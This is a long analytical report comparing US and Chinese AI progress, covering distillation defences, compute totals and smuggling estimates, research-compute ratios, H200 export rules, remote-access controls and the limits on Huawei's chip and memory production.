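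In their advisory, the agencies recommended another hidden measure, which was to subtly alter the answers sent to suspected distillers so that the data would be less useful. They also asked companies to look for suspicious patterns of use and share what they found. Altered answers could harm customers whom a company wrongly suspects. The agencies also acknowledged that Chinese companies already checked the quality of answers to detect such defences.

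If distillation matters as much as Chhabra thinks and these measures work, Chinese models should fall further behind. The gap grew in the autumn on several metrics, but Fable 5.2's large improvement could explain much of that without any change in distillation. A clearer sign would be Chinese models improving more slowly than before for several releases in a row.

### How much of the gap is hidden

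Tang was partly right that Chinese open-weight successes gave a misleading picture of the gap. If American companies typically hold their best models for about three months before release and Chinese companies for about one, the lag is roughly nine months, instead of the seven measured from public models. The two-month difference comes from keeping models unreleased, not from keeping released models closed, and most of the evidence for it dates from after his speech.

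The Chinese holding period is the weakest part of that estimate, because an outsider can't tell whether DeepSeek or Zhipu has a much better model in private. Even full access might not show how capable an internal model is. METR saw confidential evidence at Anthropic for its October assessment, but reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure what it meant too.

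American companies have begun to publish more about their AI development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI does, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its compute. These figures don't show how good its unreleased models are. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports Anthropic's pretraining loss over time, as OpenAI had done for its own models in November. Pretraining loss could reveal progress before a release, but it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, and two companies' losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text. To compare the countries this way, Chinese developers would have to publish their losses too.

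## How much compute each side has and what it is used for

Lin based his low odds on the beliefs that US compute might be 10 to 100 times China's, and that American developers used much of theirs for research while Chinese developers used most of theirs to serve customers. According to the best estimates, US compute was about eight times China's when he spoke, slightly below his range. The ratio of OpenAI's research spending to a Chinese start-up's was well within it. His claim about serving customers is harder to check, and it probably fits Alibaba better than Zhipu.

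### The national totals

Researchers add up chips of different speeds by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) with the same computing power. Published figures for China's share of the world's AI compute still range from 5% to 15%, mostly because researchers count different things.

The most widely quoted split of compute, in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), gives the United States 75%, five times China's 15%. MUFG credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, whose data cover large computing clusters that researchers could verify. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because little is public about China's clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also points out that a cluster's location doesn't show who uses it, since customers can rent many clusters remotely.

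Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, estimates that 72% of the compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10%, or a seventh as much, is in China, including chips China made itself. The estimate is based mainly on customs records. Advanced AI chips are easier to trace because nearly all of them pass through Taiwan for packaging. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), China has about 18% of the chips by number, so its average chip has only about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. The US share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

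The ratio is larger when measured by who owns the compute. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%, about 13 times as much as the Chinese companies. But the Chinese figure leaves out the many chips that were smuggled in.

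Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first starts from indictments and news investigations, which describe the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI scaled this figure up, assuming that investigators had probably found about a quarter of the trade, and then reduced it to allow for false accusations and chips that never reached China. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. The first method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second gave 700,000. Combining them gave 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

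Trade records also point to large-scale smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a higher figure than Epoch's median, reporting that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. That would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents if those chips did as much work per unit of power as OpenAI's, though some may have arrived in 2026.

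Epoch's figures suggest that at the end of 2025, ten days before the summit, the five American companies had roughly eight times as much compute as China. Epoch puts the 300,000 H100-equivalents known to have been smuggled at a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself, which implies a legal total of about 1.2 million. Adding Epoch's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents brings China's total to about 1.9 million. Epoch also describes 660,000 as roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a world total of about 22 million. The five American companies' 71% share of that is nearly 16 million. Across Epoch's range for smuggling, they had about six to ten times as much compute as China.

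The world total is also uncertain. Stanford HAI (2026) puts it at 17.1 million, but the stock has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so the difference is less than three months' growth. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, Dan Wang gives a ratio of about seven.

None of these totals shows how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad, which US rules have generally allowed. This compute could matter a great deal for training. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of Shanghai's AI conference in July, says that Chinese developers still train their best models largely on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, which they use through partners outside China. If Chinese companies rented as much compute abroad as smugglers had brought in, China would have had about 2.5 million H100-equivalents to use, and the ratio would be about six. The newsletter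 writer Michael Parekh (2026) reports that in November Washington moved against both smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, so China may lose some of this compute.

China's total includes idle chips, which contribute nothing to models such as Qwen and Kimi. Some Chinese local governments built data centres during the boom of 2023 and 2024 and then struggled to find customers for them. The United States has idle chips too, and nobody has a good count for either country.

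Lin's lower figure, a factor of ten, is therefore a fair, if slightly high, estimate of the gap between the two countries. A factor of 100 is much too high for the chips they already have, but closer for the chips they can make. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that in 2026 American companies will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, mostly in Taiwanese factories, and Huawei only 62,000 to 160,000. The American total is 43 to 111 times Huawei's. This comparison leaves out China's other chipmakers and the chips China imports, so it describes the gap China would face if it had to rely on Huawei alone.

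### What the spending buys

The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on AI data centres in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is about 2% of US GDP and roughly two-thirds of what companies and governments are spending worldwide.

Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Brookings reports that Microsoft's capital spending on AI was about $80 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, and their average is about nine times Alibaba's yearly figure. OpenAI, which owns very few chips, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, nearly as much as Alibaba's three-year plan.

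A dollar also buys less compute in China when spent on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that cost an estimated $6.4 billion and holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about $79,000 each. In the largest smuggling case, $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers contained about 141,000 H100-equivalents, or $18,000 each at the manufacturer's prices. The Huawei figure includes buildings and power equipment, but these normally cost less than the chips, so they can't explain most of the difference. Horinger has about 7% of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

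Chinese companies were limited by how fast they could get and install hardware, as well as by money. In November 2025, Tencent told investors that it would spend less that year than it had planned because AI chips were hard to get. Alibaba said the same month that it couldn't add servers fast enough to keep up with customers' orders.

American companies are short of chips too. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, concluded in May that chip production had begun to limit how much more compute could be built, because demand had exceeded manufacturers' forecasts and new factories take years to build. American companies therefore have spare compute only in comparison with Chinese ones. Their researchers also compete with paying customers for chips, but the companies have far more chips to divide between the two.

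### One company against another

Li asked about companies, but the companies that build the best models do not own most American compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025, including rented chips.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
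| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million, just over a quarter of the world's stock. OpenAI alone used nearly as much as there was in all of China.

How far a Chinese developer trailed OpenAI depends on its share of China's 1.9 million. A company with a third would have had about 620,000, and OpenAI almost three times that. A start-up with a fiftieth would have had fewer than 40,000, and OpenAI nearly 50 times that. These shares are hypothetical, but the range is realistic because China has both huge internet companies and small independent laboratories. "One to two orders of magnitude" describes the start-ups' position well, but it may be too pessimistic for the largest companies.

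Two start-ups, Zhipu and MiniMax, had to disclose how much they spent on compute for research and development when they listed in Hong Kong. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares their spending with OpenAI's. Zhipu spent $216 million in the year to June 2025, and MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, or 23 times as much as Zhipu and 35 times as much as MiniMax.

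Those periods don't match, and OpenAI's spending was rising quickly. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for 2025. If OpenAI spent evenly within each year, it spent about $7 billion in Zhipu's period and $8 billion in MiniMax's, which raises the ratios to 32 and 57. Zhipu's figure covers only fees to outside providers, not the use of its own machines, so its true ratio is somewhat lower.

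The gap between the leading companies has probably grown since then. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, faster than the world's total stock grew, and its 2026 budget is about three times the previous year's. But Epoch AI expects that within a few years the top labs may be using so much of the world's compute that their own compute can grow only about as fast as chip production does.

### How much goes to research

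Lin was right that OpenAI put a great deal of its compute into research. In 2024 it spent about $5 billion on research and training, nearly three-quarters of the total, and $1.8 billion on serving. In 2025 the split was roughly even, and serving cost about $4 billion from August to December alone.

OpenAI's researchers had more compute at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, even though customers took a larger share, because the total grew so much. If these shares of spending also applied to the chips in use at the end of each year, research compute tripled from about 290,000 H100-equivalents to 870,000.

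Research and serving have also become harder to separate. When an OpenAI researcher asks an agent to write code for an experiment, the chips run a finished model, just as they would for a customer, but the purpose is research. A company short of chips for serving will also be short of chips for this kind of research.

The main evidence on the Chinese side is Lin's remark that delivery took "the vast majority" of compute. But he was speaking from experience at Alibaba, a cloud company that, like Microsoft and Amazon, uses most of its chips for customers. He was comparing that kind of company with OpenAI, which rents its compute and can give half of it to research. A fairer comparison might be between the Qwen team's share of Alibaba's chips and Google DeepMind's share of Google's, but neither company publishes that figure.

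Zhipu, by contrast, probably had little compute and used most of it for research before its coding products became popular. Its revenue in 2024 was only about $43 million, a fifth of its yearly research compute bill. Zhipu had free users and may have lost money on serving, but it would have had to lose an enormous amount for serving to take most of its compute.

In Geopolitechs' version of the panel, Lin also says that American companies selling access to models had told him how much their customers used them for coding, and that China hadn't yet seen demand on that scale. This makes the shortage look worse, because delivery was already using up most of Alibaba's compute before coding demand, the heaviest kind, had reached that level.

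It appears to have arrived in 2026, though partly from abroad. Graylin and colleagues found that text models still earned little in China and that foreign customers had become the main source of growth. Foreign companies can take on some of this work. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that Chinese models also run on American chips in other companies' data centres.

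Revenue gives a rough check on how much compute Chinese companies use for serving. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If OpenAI and Anthropic used half their compute for serving, that was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At the same revenue per chip-hour, the Chinese companies would need a tenth of that, 150,000, or 8% of China's total. But they charge much less. If they earned a fifth as much per chip-hour, they would need 750,000, or 40%. Free users and Alibaba's other cloud customers would add to this. Lin's claim is therefore possible for the country as a whole, but only if cheap and free services use a large number of chips.

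### The research ratio

The two parts of Lin's argument combine in one formula:

$$\text{research ratio} = \text{total ratio} \times \frac{\text{US research share}}{\text{Chinese research share}}$$

The table starts with Lin's own range and with shares of 60% and 20%, which are invented. The other rows use the estimate of OpenAI's compute and its even split in 2025, but the Chinese shares are still guesses.

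| Comparison | Total ratio | US research share | Chinese research share | Research ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin's lower figure | 10 | 60% | 20% | 30 |
| Lin's higher figure | 100 | 60% | 20% | 300 |
| OpenAI and a company with a tenth of China's compute, mostly used for delivery | 9 | 50% | 20% | 23 |
| OpenAI and the same company, with an even split | 9 | 50% | 50% | 9 |
| OpenAI and a start-up with a fiftieth of China's compute, mostly used for research | 47 | 50% | 75% | 31 |

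A large company with many customers and a small one with few can be about equally far behind OpenAI in research compute. The last row is also close to the 32-fold difference in spending between OpenAI and Zhipu. A ratio of 300 looks very unlikely for any leading Chinese developer, while a ratio between 10 and 60 fits both the chip estimates and the companies' accounts.

The fourth row shows that if a company raised the share of its compute used for research from 20% to 50%, the ratio would fall from 23 to 9 without any new chips. Tang's July decision to put research ahead of short-term sales is a step in this direction, but a company that turns customers away gives up revenue.

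### Why spare compute helps research

The final training run, which produces the finished model, uses only a small part of a developer's research compute. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute, 12.3% of Zhipu's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. Most of the rest went on experiments, on generating training data and on models that the companies never released.

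To estimate the cost of a final run, Denain and Wu use the formula:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{chip's peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Kimi K2's pretraining took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. On chips with a peak speed of about $10^{15}$ operations per second, and at 25% utilisation (the fraction of peak speed that the training run achieves), it would have needed about 3.4 million chip-hours. At two dollars per chip-hour, which is within the range they assume, that would cost less than seven million dollars.

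DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for its V3 model also covered only the final training run. Such figures leave out the work of choosing the design, data and settings, so they make it look as if a laboratory with a modest budget can compete with OpenAI.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas for improving a model, and on average five of them would work at full size. A small test uses 1% as much compute as a large one, and on average it passes four of the five good ideas and 19 of the 95 bad ones. The laboratory then has to run 23 large tests to find the four improvements. The whole search uses as much compute as 24 large tests, compared with 100 if the laboratory skipped the small tests. A laboratory with a tenth of that compute can examine only ten ideas, and its chance of finding at least one improvement is about one in three, compared with 98% for the larger laboratory.

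Moonshot's trouble with the Muon optimiser is an example of a problem that small tests can miss. It appeared in a 53-billion-parameter model, so a team that could afford only small test runs might have first encountered it during its most expensive training run.

If followers can skip many of the leader's failed experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their research compute. Denain and Wu tested this prediction. MiniMax's share, 22.6%, fits it, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, which would be another way of learning from the leader. But Zhipu's share is close to OpenAI's, and so is MiniMax's, at about 12%, if its video models are left out because their training cost is very uncertain. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but the figures give little support to the idea that Chinese laboratories can skip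 most of the failed experiments.

### Whether abundance breeds waste

Lin had also said that rich labs waste GPUs. Brendan Burke, the Futurum analyst, made much the same point to Osmonbekov, calling American labs "token hogs" because they design their systems for exploration. He thought they had at first used more compute on an inefficient form of attention.

The invented search above shows why some waste is likely. If the richer laboratory doubled its budget and tested 200 ideas, its chance of finding at least one improvement would rise only from 98% to almost 100%. It would find about eight improvements instead of four, but the extra ones might overlap or add little. Denain and Wu note that experiments also use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers find out why.

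But Burke's reason for the waste is also a reason to have the compute, because a laboratory that cut its failures would also lose some of its discoveries. Lin himself seemed to accept this when he warned start-ups that build products on other companies' models. He said that when a model company gets stuck, it can "burn GPUs" and train its way past the problem, an advantage he thought hard to compete with.

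Most of the evidence that scarce compute has benefits comes from work that made known kinds of model cheaper, such as Moonshot's and DeepSeek's work on attention. OpenAI, by contrast, introduced a new kind of model, its first reasoning model, in 2024, when it spent about $5 billion on research compute. The compute may not have been the reason, because OpenAI also had very good researchers and an early start.

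Scarcity also wastes engineers' time. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese engineers spend a lot of time adapting models to domestic chips, while American engineers can spend most of that time on the models themselves. Some of this work makes the models more efficient, as Lin hoped, but much of it only gets programs that already ran on Nvidia's chips to run on Huawei's.

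## Export controls, the H200 and the limits of Chinese chipmaking

The US limits which AI chips Chinese companies may buy, and Chinese factories can't yet make enough good ones to replace those it restricts. President Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, but for much of 2026 the Chinese government held back purchases that the US had approved. Chinese companies therefore got far fewer H200s than the approvals suggested, and by late November Nvidia had stopped shipping them.

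### The rules on the day of the summit

The US Commerce Department introduced broad controls on AI chip exports to China in October 2022. At first, they covered only chips that could both calculate and exchange data with other chips quickly. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as its best chip but had slower connections, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to chips like the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's processing speed.

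In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted more of what China needs to make its own chips, including additional chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. A later rule extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to businesses they own, but the government suspended it from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025).

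Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the US government received 25% of the money, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The announcement did not itself change the law, so when the panel met on 10 January, officials still applied a presumption of denial, meaning they would normally refuse a licence. The new rule took effect five days later.

### What the January rule allowed

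The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) promised case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the H200's level. To qualify, a chip must read its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second and have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. For the H200:

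$$\text{TPP} \approx 989 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800$$

The H200 has a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, so it meets both limits. AMD's MI325X narrowly meets them too. Nvidia's B300, from the newer Blackwell generation that American developers use, has a TPP of at least 40,000 and remained under the presumption of denial.

The seller also had to show that exports would not delay American orders or use up factory capacity needed for them. Total sales of a chip to China could not exceed half of what the seller had shipped to American users, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples from every shipment. Chinese companies' data centres in other countries did not qualify.

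Two of the rule's conditions matter particularly for the companies at the summit. The rule excludes companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, a blacklist that has included Tang's company, Zhipu, since January 2025, so Zhipu could not buy H200s under the new policy or rent licensed ones from another Chinese company. Customers who rent the chips also need the bureau's approval to pass on models trained on them to anyone the licence doesn't name. Read literally, this could stop a developer from publishing an open-weight model trained on rented H200s.

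The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government could not collect the 25% as an export tax. It instead raised tariffs on imported chips in the same performance range, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains. Nvidia then had to bring the chips, which TSMC manufactures in Taiwan, through the United States on their way to China.

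### From approval to delivery

The best data on approvals come from a congressional disclosure on 19 November. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports requests to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China. The Commerce Department approved the sale of more than 879,000 of them. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) adds that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter, who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

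China had the equivalent of about 1.9 million H100s at the end of 2025. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so adding 879,000 H200s would have increased that total by almost half.

But Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. By May, Washington had cleared about ten companies to buy H200s, but none had received any. In July, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to say how many it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000. A few days later, Kessler told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

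By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Now Finance's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, which relays a Financial Times report, adds that regulators let companies ship the chips to Hong Kong and use them there, because Beijing preferred to keep them off the mainland to help Chinese chipmakers. But Hong Kong had too few data centres, and there were worries about its power supply. Nvidia had about 500,000 H200s in stock, mostly reserved for Chinese customers.

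Sales then rose quickly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That would be roughly 89,000 H200s at about $27,000 each, the price Reuters reported in December 2025.

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Sellers asked to export, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
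| Washington approved | 879,000 |
| Beijing might allow, as of July | Under 200,000 |
| Nvidia delivered, August to October (estimated from revenue) | About 89,000 |

On 17 November Nvidia announced it had stopped these shipments, days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down. China had accounted for only about 2% of the $107.6 billion Nvidia earned from data-centre products in the quarter.

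Semafor's analyst had suggested that the speakers at the summit were lobbying Beijing, not Washington, for permission to buy Nvidia's chips. Whether or not they were, Beijing's permission proved harder to get. Tencent had American approval for 150,000 chips and is known to have received about 10,000.

### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could also rent newer chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May that sellers needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere. This requirement did not prevent a Malaysian data centre, for example, from buying Blackwell chips and renting them to a Chinese developer.

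In November the department issued a rule to restrict such arrangements. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim was to prevent companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Since 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips has needed a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre, or a group of linked data centres, that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to Chinese-headquartered companies.

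Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H200s. At 25% utilisation, these would take a little over three years to complete the hypothetical Kimi K3 training run used earlier, which requires $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The limit allows experiments and small services but not the training of a leading model.

The rule also requires licences for most sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Chinese developers may therefore not lose this compute immediately, and a model released in early 2027 could still have been trained on it.

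Members of Congress have tried to put tighter limits into law. Two days after the summit, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote use. The November rule has much the same aim, but works by regulating the supply of chips to the data centre. On 21 January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales. Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to check where exported chips are.

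### How the H200 compares

The H200 was about two years old when sales to China began. The table compares it with newer chips that American laboratories use and with Huawei's chips. Speeds are for calculations with 16-bit numbers, and prices are approximate.

| Chip | Date | Trillion operations per second | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 990 | 4.8 | $27,000 |
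| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2,500 | 8.0 | $50,000 |
| Google Ironwood | 2025 | 2,300 | 7.4 | Mainly for rent |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 800 | 3.2 | $21,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Planned for late 2026 | 500 | 4.0 | Unknown |

The B300 costs almost twice as much as the H200 but calculates two and a half times as fast, so an American company that buys it gets about a third more computing per dollar. The 950DT looks slower than the 910C because Huawei designed it for 8-bit numbers, which many newer models use. At 8 bits it should perform 1,000 trillion operations per second, half as many as the H200.

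Huawei's price is uncertain. The figure for the 910C is a share of the roughly $8 million Huawei reportedly charged for a 384-chip system. At that price, Huawei's computing costs about the same as the H200's. Epoch AI's estimate for the Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia was several times higher.

Huawei partly makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its 384-chip system calculates about 1.7 times as fast as a 72-chip Nvidia system from the generation before the B300. It also draws nearly four times as much power, though that matters less in a country with plenty of electricity. But Nvidia is improving its chips too, and has begun shipping its next generation, Vera Rubin, which can read memory at about 22 terabytes per second.

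### Printing chips without EUV

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon disc, called a wafer, coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The finest lines it can print depend on the wavelength of the light:

$$\text{half-pitch} = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{\text{NA}}$$

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, $\lambda$ is the wavelength, NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and $k_1$ depends on the process. The best machines China has been able to buy use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an NA of 1.35. With $k_1$ at 0.28, their half-pitch is about 40 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and have an NA of 0.33, so their half-pitch is about 11 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China.

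The most tightly packed wires on a chip like the 910C need a half-pitch of about 20 nanometres. SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, can make them by printing half of the lines, etching them into the wafer, coating it again and printing the other half in the gaps. Two passes reduce the half-pitch from 40 nanometres to 20, and four can reduce it to 10. The second set of lines must align with the first to within a few nanometres, or some wires will end up too close together and may short-circuit.

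Chipmakers can avoid some alignment errors by printing one set of lines, growing a thin film on both sides of each and then removing the original lines. This leaves two lines for every one printed. But it requires more steps to deposit and etch material, and usually another mask to cut the lines to length.

Repeated patterning slows the factory down, because a machine that prints a layer in four passes can handle only a quarter as many wafers as one that needs a single pass. Each additional step can also leave defects. If defects fall at random, the yield, meaning the share of chips that work, is roughly:

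$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

Here $A$ is the chip's area and $D$ is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. If extra patterning raised $D$ from 0.10 to 0.14 per square centimetre, the yield for a phone chip of one square centimetre would fall from 90% to 87%. For a large AI die (a single piece of silicon) of 6.65 square centimetres, it would fall from 51% to 39%. This helps explain how SMIC can supply chips for a successful phone while Huawei remains short of AI chips.

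If the extra steps also raise the cost of a wafer from $10,000 to $14,000, each working AI die costs about $440 instead of $240. Huawei could easily absorb the extra $200 per die in a chip that sells for about $20,000, and the state could subsidise it. The lost output is much harder to replace, because SMIC would need more machines or a better yield.

### Memory as a separate limit

A Chinese company could solve its lithography problem and still be unable to build enough AI chips, because it would also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers make HBM by thinning ordinary memory chips, stacking eight or more, and connecting them with thousands of tiny vertical wires, and one bad layer or connection can ruin the stack.

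Memory speed matters because a model has to read its parameters to produce each token. For one user, the highest possible speed is:

$$\text{tokens per second} = \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes of parameters read per token}}$$

If a model uses all of its 100 billion parameters for every token and stores each in one byte, a 910C can read them all 32 times a second, an H200 48 times and a B300 80 times. Serving many users at once helps because they can share each reading, but the chip must also store data for each user's text, and long conversations use up its memory.

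SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make almost all of the world's HBM. Huawei bought a large stock before the December 2024 controls. When that runs out, it will depend mainly on Chinese suppliers such as CXMT. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that CXMT could make about two million stacks in 2026. A 910C uses eight, so that would be enough for about 250,000 chips. Huawei says its 950 series uses memory of its own design, but the company still needs a factory that can make that memory in large numbers.

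### From wafers to chips a year

A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across. If $d$ is its diameter and $A$ the area of a die, the number of whole dies that fit on it is about:

$$N = \frac{\pi d^2}{4A} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2A}}$$

For a die of 665 square millimetres, about the size of those in the 910C, the formula gives 80 dies per wafer. The second term accounts for the incomplete dies around the edge.

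Suppose SMIC uses 3,500 wafers a month, or 42,000 a year, for the 910C. Each chip contains two dies. If 40% of the dies work, and 90% of the finished chips survive being joined to their memory, the output is:

$$42{,}000 \times 80 \times 0.40 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.90 \approx 605{,}000$$

At 16-bit precision, a 910C is about 80% as fast as an H200 and 32% as fast as a B300. The table shows how the result changes with the yield, and what it would be if only two million memory stacks were available.

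| Case | 910Cs a year | Equivalent H200s | Equivalent B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% yield | 302,000 | 242,000 | 97,000 |
| 40% yield | 605,000 | 484,000 | 194,000 |
| 60% yield | 907,000 | 726,000 | 290,000 |
| 40% yield, two million memory stacks | 250,000 | 200,000 | 80,000 |

The number of wafers is invented, but the second row is close to Huawei's own target of about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, which Bloomberg reported in September 2025. Feith cites a more recent estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026. That whole range is below the figure in the second row, and it includes the figure in the row limited by memory. If memory is the constraint, better lithography would not produce more finished chips for now.

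Huawei's past sales are a poor guide to what Chinese factories can make. TSMC made more than two million Ascend dies for a company that appears to have passed them on to Huawei, and some of the 910Cs that Huawei sold in 2025 contained them. But SMIC has been expanding, and the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that it planned to double its capacity for this class of chip in 2026.

By this estimate, the 879,000 chips that Washington approved would have provided more computing power than Huawei's 2026 output, even if Huawei achieved a 60% yield. The roughly 89,000 H200s that Nvidia delivered in one quarter probably provided between 70% and 180% as much computing power as the chips Huawei made in that quarter.

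### China's own EUV machine

To make EUV light, ASML's machines fire a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb the light, so the process runs in a vacuum and uses extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses. A competitor has to master each of these technologies and make them work together continuously.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. It produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted it to make them by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took nearly two decades to get from a prototype to machines that customers used for commercial products.

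Li's question covered January 2029 to January 2031. Even if the team meets the government's target, chipmakers will need time to build enough machines and learn to use them. EUV is therefore unlikely to improve a Chinese company's chances much in that period, except perhaps at the very end. But SMIC has kept improving without EUV. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found that SMIC had made a Huawei phone chip with a process better than its earlier ones but still behind the 5-nanometre processes that TSMC and Samsung had introduced years before.

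### Leaving Nvidia's software

Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, dates from 2007. Researchers who write models in PyTorch, the most widely used AI framework, rarely deal with CUDA directly, but PyTorch relies on libraries that Nvidia has spent years tuning for its chips. Huawei offers an alternative to CUDA, called CANN, and a way to run PyTorch on it. The ordinary parts of a model may work immediately, but a new kind of attention mechanism may need code that nobody has written for Huawei's chips.

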